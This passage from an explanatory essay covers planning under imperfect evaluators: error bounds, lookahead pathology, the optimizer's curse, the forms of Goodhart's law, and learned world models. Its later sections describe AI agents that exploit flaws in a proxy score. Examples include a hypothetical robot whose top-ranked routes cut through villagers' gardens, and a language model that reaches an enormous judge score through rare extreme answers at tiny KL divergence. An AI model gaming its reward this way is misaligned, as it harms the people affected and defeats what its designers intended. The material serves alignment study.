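For many problems nobody knows a useful relaxation, but an agent can learn an estimate from experience. A *value function* takes a state and predicts how well things will go from there. A chess program can learn one from many positions and the results of the games they came from. It then searches a few moves ahead and applies the value function to the positions it reaches, instead of searching every line to the end of the game.

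Even very good programs make large errors in these estimates. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested the chess program Stockfish on about 200,000 positions. They compared its immediate evaluation of each position with the result of a search 20 moves deep (counting each player's moves separately), which they used as a proxy for the truth. The immediate evaluations of winning and losing positions overlapped, particularly in positions that arise when both sides play well. Stockfish still plays superbly because it also searches ahead.

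An agent can also use a *learned world model*, as MuZero does. The agent feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, until it reaches the end of the plan. It can use the same model for many goals.

Finally, a judge can score a whole plan. A town council might ask an engineer to rank five proposals for a new bridge, and a neural network can learn to predict such rankings from past examples. Judges are useful when nobody can write down the utility function. However, a judge usually scores a *description* of a plan. If the description doesn't mention that the timbers are rotten, the judge may give the plan the same score as one with sound timbers.

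### Heuristics that only guide the search

Language models can also write heuristics as ordinary computer code. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave language models a description of a planning domain, such as moving blocks, and asked for a Python function that estimates the number of actions left. They requested 25 functions per domain, tried each on training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. The test problems were generally much larger than the training problems, with up to 488 blocks compared with 29 in training.

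Functions written by the language model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test problems, while FF solved 243 in the same planning program. A leading machine-learning method solved 371, although it ran in a much faster program. But in one domain, where robots paint floor tiles, the R1 function solved 4 problems and FF solved 10.

Some of these functions give very inaccurate estimates. The one for blocks adds 1 for each misplaced block and another 2 for every block on top of it. A tower of ten misplaced blocks gets an estimate of 100, although 40 actions are enough to take it apart and put every block in its place. Every plan the program found was still valid, because the program itself applied the rules of the domain and checked whether it had reached the goal. The heuristic only affected the order in which the program explored states, so errors could make the search slower or the plan longer.

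How much slower depends on the search method. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) compared two methods on 900 test problems. *Greedy best-first search* always explores the state with the lowest estimate and can return to an earlier state if it gets stuck. *Hill climbing* moves only to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, and stops if there isn't one.

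| How the heuristic was made | Solved by best-first search | Solved by hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF, from a relaxed problem | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 by a language model | 573 | 430 |
| Language model revises it after hearing which problem it failed | 572.7 | 412.3 |
| Language model revises it after seeing a counterexample | – | 623.3 |

The fractions are averages over three runs. FF's estimates were the same in both columns, but the planner solved a tenth as many problems when it could not go back.

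To make the heuristics in the last row, Pereira and colleagues used a program to check that hill climbing could never get stuck on the training problems. Whenever the program found a state with no better neighbour, it stopped and showed that state to the language model, which wrote a new version of the heuristic. In one example, two towers of two blocks had to swap their top blocks. The first heuristic estimated that 4 actions were needed from the start and 5 after either possible first action, so a hill climber would never have moved. The true numbers are 6 and 5. The heuristic was wrong only about the starting state, but that error of 2 was enough to prevent any progress. The revised version accounted for the blocks being in each other's way and gave 6 for the starting state.

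This method took an average of 3.4 attempts per domain instead of 25. In 2,700 runs on test problems, hill climbing got stuck only once, and the other failures were due to the time limit. This is strong experimental evidence, but it doesn't prove that the heuristics will work on every larger problem, because the program had only checked small problems, for at most 30 seconds each.

An agent that insists on the best plan may have to search a huge number of states, even with a nearly perfect heuristic. Suppose a robot has 30 jobs to do in any order, each taking one action, and its heuristic underestimates the number of remaining actions by 1 until it reaches the goal. After k jobs, A* estimates the plan's total length as f = k + (30 − k − 1) = 29. A finished plan has f = 30, so A* has to explore every unfinished combination of jobs, over a billion of them, before it accepts a plan that any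 order of jobs would have given it. Greedy best-first search would finish almost at once with the same heuristic, because it doesn't have to rule out a shorter plan. In 2008, Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger proved that A* has the same problem in several standard planning domains, with heuristics that are off by only a small constant.

### What a wrong score costs

So far the heuristic has only guided a search that could test for success without it. The delivery robot has no such test, so an error in S(p) can change what it does.

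We can still limit the damage if we know how large the errors are. Suppose every score is within e of the true value. Let p be the plan that the agent chooses and p* the plan with the highest true value. Then:

V(p*) ≤ S(p*) + e, because the score of p* is off by at most e;

S(p*) ≤ S(p), because the agent chose p;

S(p) ≤ V(p) + e, because the score of p is off by at most e.

Together these give V(p*) ≤ V(p) + 2e, so **the agent loses at most 2e** by choosing p. The loss can be that large if the evaluator underrates the best plan by e and overrates the chosen one by e.

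Suppose the robot puts the probability that the old bridge holds at 0.98, but the true probability is 0.8. The shortcut is then worth 30 × 0.8 − 22 = 2.0, while the road is still worth 6. The robot scores the shortcut at 7.4 and takes it, which loses 4.0 per trip on average compared with the road. The shortcut turns out 2 better than the road when the bridge holds, but 28 worse on the one trip in five, on average, when it fails.

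The largest error here is 7.4 − 2.0 = 5.4, so the general bound would allow a loss of 10.8. The actual loss is smaller because the robot scored the road correctly and scored the shortcut only 1.4 higher, so only the part of the error beyond 1.4 causes a loss. If the bridge held with probability 0.94, the robot would overrate the shortcut by 1.2, but the shortcut's true value of 6.2 would still make it the better choice, so the error would cause no loss. Similarly, an evaluator that overrates every plan by 100 causes no loss because the ranking stays the same.

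The opposite mistake does less harm. If the bridge holds with probability 0.98 and the robot thinks it's 0.8, it takes the road and gives up only 1.4 in utility. The robot can lose at most 2 by wrongly avoiding the bridge, but up to 28 by wrongly crossing it. An engineer who can improve only some of the robot's estimates should therefore start with those that could make a disastrous plan look good.

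### When the agent keeps choosing

An agent that makes many choices can lose a little each time. Suppose it receives a reward at each step, and a reward t steps from now counts g^t times as much as one now, where the *discount factor* g is below 1. Its value function is within e of the truth for every state. At each step, it takes the action with the highest sum of the immediate reward and g times the estimated value of the next state. We assume it knows the rewards and the probabilities of the next states, so only the value function is wrong.

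Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved in 1994 that such an agent loses at most

2ge / (1 − g)

compared with the best possible policy. We can see where this comes from by using the 2e bound again. The value estimate is multiplied by g, so each total is off by at most ge, and a single choice loses at most 2ge. The same can happen at the next step, where it counts for g as much, and at the step after that, where it counts for g². The sum 2ge(1 + g + g² + …) equals 2ge/(1 − g).

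With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, which is 198 times the error in the value function. With g = 0.9 and the same e, it is only 0.18, because future rewards count for less.

A small example reaches the bound. A robot outside its depot can go in without penalty, after which nothing more happens, or wait outside for a penalty of 0.0198 per step. Going in is the right choice, and both places have a true value of 0. But the robot's value function gives 0.01 for outside and −0.01 for inside. With a discount factor of 0.99, going in scores 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099. Waiting scores −0.0198 + 0.99 × 0.01, which is also −0.0099. If the robot breaks ties by waiting, it waits forever, and the discounted penalties add up to 1.98.

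The robot could be wrong by at most 0.01 about either place, and it lost less than 0.02 each time it waited. It lost so much in total because it faced the same misleading comparison every time. If its errors had varied from state to state, it would probably have gone in eventually, so we should read the bound as a worst case.

### How prediction errors build up

Errors in the world model cause a related problem. They accumulate, because the agent uses each prediction to make the next. If the real state has a 1% chance of departing from the predicted one at each step, the probability that the prediction is still right is 0.99^30, or about 74%, after 30 steps and about 37% after 100.

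The error in a plan's score grows faster than the plan's length, at least at first, because a longer plan gives the model more chances to go wrong and an early mistake can affect more steps. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1, and once one prediction is wrong, the model's predictions for all later steps can be completely wrong. The expected error in the total can then reach about 4.2 for a 30-step plan and about 15.2, more than three times as much, for a 60-step plan.

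Whether this happens in practice depends on the environment. Imagine that a model misplaces the robot by 1 cm at each step, and that any existing gap between prediction and reality is multiplied by L before the next one is added. After n steps the gap is

1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1) cm.

If L = 1, the gap after 30 steps is 30 cm. If L = 0.8, for instance because the robot is moving along a channel that pushes it back towards the middle, the gap never reaches 5 cm. If L = 1.2, the gap grows to almost 12 metres. One-step accuracy that is excellent in one setting can be useless in another, so a low one-step error doesn't by itself show that a model is good enough for planning.

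The agent can keep the gap small by looking around. A robot that checks its position every five steps has to predict only five steps ahead before it can correct itself. This is one reason to choose a policy instead of a fixed plan. Checking doesn't help if the mistake can't be undone, as when the robot is already halfway across the bridge when it finds out about the timbers.

### Why a small average error isn't enough

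The bounds on the loss from a wrong score use the largest error over all plans or states. Nobody can measure that error when there are 10^30 plans. Developers can measure the average error on a sample, but this is much less informative.

Let D(p) be the probability that plan p appears in the sample, and let a be the average error:

a = Σ D(p) · |S(p) − V(p)|, summed over all plans p

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so no single term can exceed a. The error for one plan can therefore be as large as a/D(p). If a plan turns up once in a million samples, its error can be a million times the average.

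Suppose the robot has a million plans, all equally likely to appear in the sample. The evaluator scores all but one of them exactly, and the best of these is worth 6. The remaining plan crosses a bridge that has already collapsed. It is worth −22, but the evaluator scores it at 8. The average error is 30 divided by a million, or 0.00003, which would look very good in a test report. But the robot picks the bridge plan because it has the highest score, and the result is worth 28 less than the best plan.

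If a manager used the evaluator to predict the value of a plan drawn at random, the expected error would be 0.00003, as the test suggested. But the robot looks for the plan with the highest score, so the evaluator's accuracy on typical plans may have little to do with its accuracy on the plan the robot chooses.

If the sample comes from the robot's past deliveries and the robot has never used the bridge, then D(p) is 0 for every plan that crosses it. The average error then puts no limit on the error for those plans, and collecting more data from the usual roads doesn't change this. Real evaluators don't necessarily fail where it would do the most damage, and a network trained on many bridges may generalise well enough to judge a new one quite well. But a low average error on familiar roads isn't evidence that it does.

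### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Chess programs play better when they search further ahead, partly because they can compute what happens instead of relying on the evaluator's estimate. But Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that there are infinitely many games in which searching further does not make up for a poor evaluator.

In a two-player game, *minimax* search looks ahead a fixed number of moves and applies the evaluator to the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that the agent picks the move with the highest value and the opponent picks the one with the lowest. Nau studied very regular games in which every position that offers a real choice has m good moves and n bad ones, and the evaluator's errors at different positions are independent. For nearly all such games and evaluators, as the search gets deeper, the chance of choosing the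 right move approaches m/(m + n), which is the chance of picking it at random. The search is sure to find the right move only if it reaches the end of the game.

Suppose each choice has one good and one bad move, and the evaluator labels every position a win or a loss, with a 10% chance of being wrong. An agent that looks one move ahead chooses correctly 90% of the time, but this falls to about 83% at three moves and about 73% at five. A deeper search relies on more of the evaluator's guesses, and taking the highest or lowest of several guesses lets a single mistake decide the result. Eventually all the moves tend to get the same value, so the agent can't tell which is better.

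Nau noted that chess and checkers don't seem to behave like this. The most common explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games resemble each other. If one is good, the others probably are too, so the evidence from several of them is more reliable than in Nau's games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) later found some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle where looking further ahead made decisions worse. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games where looking further ahead helps overall probably contain parts where it makes decisions worse.

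Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether a newer method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, has the same problem. This method became famous through the Go program AlphaGo. It explores one line of play at a time, estimates the value of the position at the end, and uses the result to update the average for every position along the way. To decide which move to explore next, the usual version picks the one with the highest

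Q + c · √(log N / n),

where Q is the average result for the move so far, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of visits to the position that the move leads to. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and a larger c makes it explore more evenly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan invented games in which they could control how often a wrong move loses. For each setting, they generated 500 games and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 rounds. When every wrong move gave the opponent a winning position, more search eventually made decisions worse for every value of c, number of available moves, and evaluator they tried. When a wrong move had a 90% chance of doing so, the effect was clearest with many available moves and a high c. At 50%, the effect almost disappeared.

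They also proved that this can happen with an evaluator that makes no mistakes. Suppose every choice has one winning and one losing move. Far enough down the tree, two thirds of the positions where the agent is to move are wins for the agent, whether its first move was right or wrong. If the search explores evenly, it averages over more and more of these positions, so the averages for the right and the wrong move become almost equal. Averaging is the wrong way to combine the evaluator's correct answers, because a player who can choose doesn't play an average move.

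The proof needs an extremely high c, above about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 rounds, but the effect appeared at much lower values in the experiments. It is still unclear whether the effect matters in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a good move were mistakes, which suggests that parts of chess resemble their games. They recommend plotting the quality of the method's decisions against the amount of search before relying on it.

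There is more direct evidence for agents without an opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied a character finding its way across maps from a commercial computer game. The character looked between 1 and 10 steps ahead, walked to the most promising place it could see, and then looked again. In 92.8% of 1,000 problems, at least one increase in how far it looked ahead led to a longer path.

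Most of this happened because, when the agent looked ahead ten steps, it also walked up to ten steps before looking again, so it had fewer chances to correct its estimates. When Luštrek and Bulitko made it search after every step, the share of problems with such an increase fell to 39.8%. That fits what we saw with world models, where frequent checks stop errors from building up.

They also blame the heuristic, which was the distance to the goal on a map with no obstacles. This estimate is never too high, so the place with the lowest estimate is likely to be one where a large obstacle makes the true distance much longer. Looking further ahead gives the agent more places to choose from, and so more chances to find a badly misjudged one. This is an instance of the optimizer's curse.

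To test the explanation, Luštrek and Bulitko replaced the heuristic with one that overestimated each distance by as much as the original had underestimated it. The share of problems in which looking further ahead made the path longer fell only slightly, to 86.2%, and severe cases became more common. But the paths were between 3.8 and 7.2 times shorter, and nearly as short as possible. The agent therefore did far better with overestimates than with underestimates of the same size. This heuristic can't be used in practice, because building it requires the true distances.

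## Why does picking the highest-scored plan favour overrated plans?

The computer game character's heuristic was never too pessimistic, but having more options can lead an agent to overrated plans even when its scores are right on average. Suppose two plans are both worth 0, and the evaluator independently gives each a score of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each plan's score correctly averages 0. But the agent picks the plan with the higher score, which is +1 unless both plans get −1. The winning score is therefore +1 three times out of four and averages 0.5, which is higher than either plan's true value.

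A plan is more likely to get the highest score when the error in its score is positive, so picking the highest-scored plan doesn't let the errors cancel out over many choices, as they would if the agent picked at random.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. In their simplest case, three plans all have a true value of 0, and each score has an independent error from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. With more plans, the overestimate grows:

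| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, reaching only about 4.9 for a million plans. These figures are in standard deviations of the evaluator's error, so errors twice as large would double the actual overestimate.

The plans don't have to be equally good. Let b be the plan with the highest true value and w the plan with the highest score. Then:

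S(w) ≥ S(b), because w has the highest score;

S(b) equals V(b) on average, because the scores are unbiased;

V(b) ≥ V(w), because b is the best plan.

The winning plan's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if scoring errors can ever change which plan wins. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or independent.

The overestimate shrinks when the plans differ a lot in true value, because errors then affect the choice less often. Smith and Winkler simulated three plans whose true values were equally spaced. With gaps of 1, equal to the standard deviation of the error, the agent chose the best plan 73% of the time and overestimated its choice by 0.54 on average. With gaps of 3, it chose correctly 98% of the time and the overestimate fell to 0.07. These numbers come from their 2007 correction. Their original simulation contained a mistake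 that gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for gaps of 1.

Averaging over many choices doesn't remove the overestimate that comes from picking the highest-scored option. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, discusses a decision tree in which an agent will face one of many situations, each with two options, and wants to know in advance how well it will do overall. The obvious method is to take the higher estimate in each situation and average the results. If the two options are always equally good and the errors are standard normal, each of those higher estimates is too high by 0.56 on average, and so is the average over a thousand situations. When the choices come one after another and their values add up, the overestimates also add up, so ten such choices make a policy look 5.6 better than it is, on average.

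### Correcting the scores

An unbiased score is right on average for a plan that we pick before seeing the scores, but picking the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) describes the same effect in scientific results. Researchers who look only at statistically significant findings overestimate the effects, especially in studies that had little chance of detecting them.

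Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a *prior*, which describes how true values vary among plans of this kind before the agent has scored any of them. They call this "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is normal with mean m and variance T, and the errors are normal with variance E, then the best estimate of a plan's true value is

m + k · (S(p) − m), where k = T / (T + E).

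The correction moves all scores toward the prior mean, and moves them further when the errors are large. Suppose the mean is 0 and the true values and errors each have a variance of 1, so that k is 1/2. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.55. The plan with that score is worth half as much on average, about 1.77.

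This works because a plan's corrected score is the average true value of all plans with the same original score. The agent can look at the scores, pick any plan, and still get a true value equal to the corrected score on average.

*All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows a plan's score and thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below it by any given amount. The possible errors cancel, so the expected true value equals the score. The agent therefore has nothing to correct and should maximise the score as before. In Smith and Winkler's model, scores vary symmetrically around the true value, rather than the true value around the score. To know which description fits an evaluator, we would have to know something about the plans as well as the evaluator.

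The correction also doesn't change the choice in the example, because halving every score leaves the ranking the same. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects on similar grounds that the optimizer's curse doesn't make people who optimise worse off than people who don't. That is right under these assumptions. On average, a random plan is worth 0, the highest-scored plan is worth 1.77, and the best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51. The highest-scored plan is worth less than its score on average, but it is still the best choice the agent can make from the scores it has.

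Disappointment can still cause harm if someone has relied on the forecast, for instance by promising a customer a delivery time. The choice itself also gets worse when the agent compares the winner with an option whose value it knows more accurately. Suppose the robot also has a familiar road that it knows to be worth exactly 2. Going by the raw scores, it picks the new plan, scored at 3.55, and gets 1.77 instead of 2.

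### When the highest score is the wrong choice

The road example is a special case of comparing plans whose scores differ in reliability. With the same prior as before (mean 0, variance 1), a plan with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has k = 1/1.25 = 0.8, so it is worth 1.6 on average. A plan with a score of 4 and an error variance of 9 has k = 1/10, so it is worth 0.4 on average. An agent that compares raw scores picks the second plan, which is worth a quarter as much as the first.

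That agent could avoid the mistake if it knew how reliable each score was. Often it doesn't, and then a very high score may itself be a sign of unreliability. Suppose half the plans have an error variance of 0.25, half have one of 9, and the agent can't tell them apart. We can work out how likely each kind is to produce a given score, and average the two corrected values accordingly:

| Score | Chance that the score is a reliable one | Average true value |
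|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 8 | almost 0 | 0.80 |

Reliable scores are rarely as high as 4, so a score of 4 almost certainly contains a large error, and the agent should prefer a plan that scores 2. A higher score doesn't make up for the loss of reliability until it reaches about 8.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the same can happen with human performance. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to occur in exceptional circumstances, where early luck builds on itself and can outweigh merit, so the most successful people may be less able than those who did moderately well. The optimizer's curse alone makes the forecast too high. When reliability varies enough between plans, the curse also predictably leads the agent to choose the wrong plan.

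### What the correction assumes

To use the correction, the agent needs a prior, the size of the errors for each plan, and the shape of both distributions. If it gets one of these wrong, some of the bias remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses a prior that is too wide. Suppose the agent assumes true values have a variance of 1, but the real variance is 0.25. With an error variance of 1, the best of 100 plans scores about 2.80. The agent halves this to 1.40, although the plan is worth 0.56.

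An agent can often estimate the prior from the scores. If the scores have a variance of 2 and the errors are known to contribute 1, the true values must contribute the other 1. Smith and Winkler, as well as Gelman, use *hierarchical* models, which estimate the prior and the individual values together. Mudd and colleagues (2025) work on large online experiments, where companies use the same data to pick the best version of a product and to measure how good it is. Their method gives each experiment its own amount of correction, which makes the results depend less on the choice of prior.

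These methods fit most plans well, but a wide search picks one of the exceptions. Suppose the robot assumes an error variance of 1 for every plan, and this is correct for 999 plans in every 1,000. The remaining plan uses a bridge no inspector has visited, and its error variance is 100. If the robot scores 10 plans, it probably won't come across one of these, and the winner is worth about 1.1. If it scores 10,000 plans, about ten of them use uninspected bridges. The best of those ten scores about 15.5, far above anything else. The robot halves this to 7.7 and takes the plan, which is worth about 0.15.

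So searching a thousand times as many plans led to a worse result, even though the robot applied the correction and its assumptions were right 99.9% of the time. Picking the highest *corrected* score favours plans for which the correction is too small. If the robot had known about the uninspected bridges, it could have used the right variance for them and gained from the wider search by choosing a plan worth about 2.7.

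### Errors with heavy tails

The rare large errors in that example came from a special group of plans, but some error distributions produce them without one. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Normal distributions have light tails, but the distributions of incomes, city sizes and financial returns are often much closer to heavy-tailed ones.

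Suppose true values are normal with variance 1, and an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The robot finds a plan with a score above 20. A true value that high is practically impossible, so nearly all of the score must be error. To score above 20, a plan worth 2 would need an error above 18, and a plan worth 0 would need one above 20. The smaller error is only 1.37 times as likely as the larger one, so the score is weak evidence that the plan is good. For a score above 200, the ratio falls to 1.03. If the errors were normal with variance 1, an error above 18 would be more than 10^16 times as likely as one above 20, so a high score would be strong evidence.

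*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two general results for errors that are independent of the true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of plans with scores above t returns to the average for all plans as t rises. An agent that accepts only plans with extremely high scores then does no better on average than one that picks at random. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of plans with scores above t increases without limit as t rises.

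Selecting more strictly by score can lead an agent to choose worse plans on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law, as in the 1/x³ example. As the agent selects more strictly, the average true value of the selected plans rises at first, then falls back to 0.5, the average for all plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even when score and true value have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

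In these results, the agent at worst does as badly as picking a plan at random, which may be bad enough if most plans are terrible. It can do worse than random only if the errors depend on how good the plan is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse plans have heavier-tailed errors. As the agent selects more strongly for high scores, the average true value of the plans it picks falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value.

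El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The evaluator underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, scores and true values had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986. The best version had a true value of 56,539. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

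Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either if they depend on the plans' true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example with standard normal true values in which the evaluator is exactly right about every plan worth less than −1 or more than 1. For the plans in between, its errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. A score of 10 then almost always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large error, because plans worth 10 are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches 0 as selection gets harder. The limit should be 1, since the better mediocre plans need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, but in either case harder selection eventually stops improving the chosen plans.

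Errors with a lighter tail can sometimes do more harm than errors with a heavier one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a case in which larger errors go with worse plans. As the agent selects harder, the average true value of the chosen plans falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. They also find that when true values and errors are jointly normal and the true values vary more than the errors, selecting harder keeps helping whatever the correlation between the two.

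Developers often train a language model to give answers that a learned judge scores highly and, as a safeguard, penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. They usually measure the departure with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can get an enormous average score with almost no divergence. Suppose its original answers score above x with probability 1/x³. It could behave as before, except that one answer in 10,000 scores above a million. This adds at least 100 to the average score with a divergence of about 0.003, while the average true value may hardly change. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, adding 100 would require a divergence of at least 5,000.

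Whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues had a judge called Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 answers from a small language model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they measured the scores and not the errors. A sample of 16,000 also contains few of the rare, extreme answers that would show whether the tail is heavy. Other researchers have found that quality declines when models optimise hard against a judge. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in those cases the judge's errors depended on the true values.

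### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but *Goodhart's law* now covers any measure that stops tracking a goal when someone optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

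*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. The score is the true value plus noise, so an agent that selects for high scores also selects for noise. A robot that picks the route with the shortest estimated time tends to arrive later than it estimated. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because the agent can apply a Bayesian correction. The two claims are compatible because the correction adjusts the forecast but doesn't remove the noise.

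In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches plans unlike those on which the evaluator was accurate. Suppose the robot has always driven between 5 and 15 km/h, and has learned that every extra km/h saves time. The highest-scored plan is to drive at 60 km/h, but at that speed the robot tips over at the first bend. A prior based on ordinary trips doesn't help, because the relationship between speed and success is different at 60 km/h. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate, since the agent's behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

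*Causal* Goodhart arises when the agent's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. Suppose inspectors repaint a bridge whenever they repair it. Freshly painted bridges then hold more often, and an evaluator trained on past crossings will give them higher scores. If the robot finds a plan that includes painting the rotten bridge, that plan will score higher even though the timbers are still rotten. The training data was accurate, but it came from a time when only inspectors painted bridges.

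*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with different aims. A toll bridge owner who learns that robots choose routes by inspection reports has a reason to pay for a favourable report. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts a case from Hanoi under French rule, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they would breed and supply more tails.

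A plan can be overrated for several of these reasons at once, but they call for different remedies. More careful statistics can handle noise. To judge the painted bridge, the robot needs a world model that represents why painted bridges hold, and to judge the toll bridge, it needs to know who wrote the report.

### Goodhart's curse

So far the score has been an estimate of the agent's own utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the gap between an agent's utility and what its designers wanted, and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes a powerful AI whose utility function approximates the values people tried to give it. Even if the approximation is unbiased in any small region, an AI that searches for the highest utility will seek out the places where its utility function overstates what people value.

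The robot's utility function gave no weight to the villagers on the bridge. With two routes to compare, this omission mattered only if the shortcut happened to harm them. A robot that can compare millions of routes will find some that save a few minutes by cutting through gardens or blocking the village well. Each gets a slightly higher utility than its harmless alternative, so the harmful routes rank highest even if the robot's predictions improve.

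This extension is less secure than Smith and Winkler's theorem. Their proof assumes that errors average to zero across repeated estimates of the same plan. A utility function that omits the villagers omits them every time, so how much the search overrates its winner depends on how strongly harm to villagers is correlated with speed. If slow routes harmed them just as much, every plan would be overrated by the same amount and the choice would not change. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore also requires that protecting some of the things people care about limits how high a plan can score. This is plausible for a search over enough plans, since protecting the gardens rules out routes and can never make the fastest one faster. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, accepts the danger but uses it to argue against building agents whose main aim is a high score.

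### What the argument needs

The selection effect depends on having many candidates. The robot that compared the road with the rotten bridge made an ordinary error, since it would have overrated the bridge just as much if the bridge had been its only route. When an agent chooses among 10^30 plans, selection can matter far more than the typical error.

The errors also have to differ between plans, since an error that all plans share leaves the ranking unchanged. For 100 equally good plans with standard normal errors, the winner's average overestimate is 2.51 if the errors are independent and 1.25 if they have a correlation of 0.75. The overestimate is also small when the errors are small compared with the differences between plans, as long as the errors have light tails. With a true-value variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.01, the highest-scored of 100 plans is overrated by only about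 0.025 on average.

If an agent can find patterns in scoring errors, independent errors do the least harm. Many planners start with one plan and keep making small changes that raise the score. If the score keeps rising with speed well beyond the point where speed becomes dangerous, such a planner can keep increasing the speed and reach a badly overrated plan after a few dozen evaluations, while random sampling might need billions.

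Finally, the agent has to select strongly for the overestimate to become large. Suppose a large set of plans are equally good and their scores have standard normal errors. An agent that picks at random from the top-scoring half overestimates its choice by 0.80 on average, and one that picks from the top tenth overestimates it by 1.75. These averages stay the same however many plans there are, but if the agent always picks the single highest score, the overestimate keeps growing as it searches more widely.

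## What happens when planners are set to optimise imperfect evaluators?

The overestimates in the last section came mostly from invented plans whose true values we knew. Researchers can measure overestimates in a working planner by letting it choose a plan, noting the score, and then carrying the plan out. If S(p) is much higher than V(p), we can't tell why from the gap alone. The evaluator may overrate all plans by the same amount, in which case a plan drawn at random would show the same gap. Or the search may have chosen this plan because its score was too high.

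*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a "value inversion", where the model and the real environment rank two options in opposite orders. This definition covers every wrong ranking, including the robot's mistake about the rotten bridge, which involved hardly any search. To show that searching caused the problem, an experiment must vary the amount of search while keeping the evaluator fixed. If more search raises the score and lowers the true value, the planner is finding the evaluator's errors. Some of the best-known experiments don't make this comparison.

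### Learned world models

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scenario from the computer game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a network to predict what happens next. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a controller that survived as long as possible in the network's predictions, and tested that controller in the real game.

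The network predicts several possible continuations and draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is.

| Temperature in training | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions, no training | – | 210 |

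At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the limit in the learned game but did slightly worse than random actions in the real one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the experiment as an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network. That description doesn't fit this row of the table very well. At a temperature of 0.10, the network failed to predict that the monsters would fire, which is the one event that matters in the game. The monsters in the learned game never fired whatever the agent did, so almost any controller would have scored about 2,100 without exploiting a quirk.

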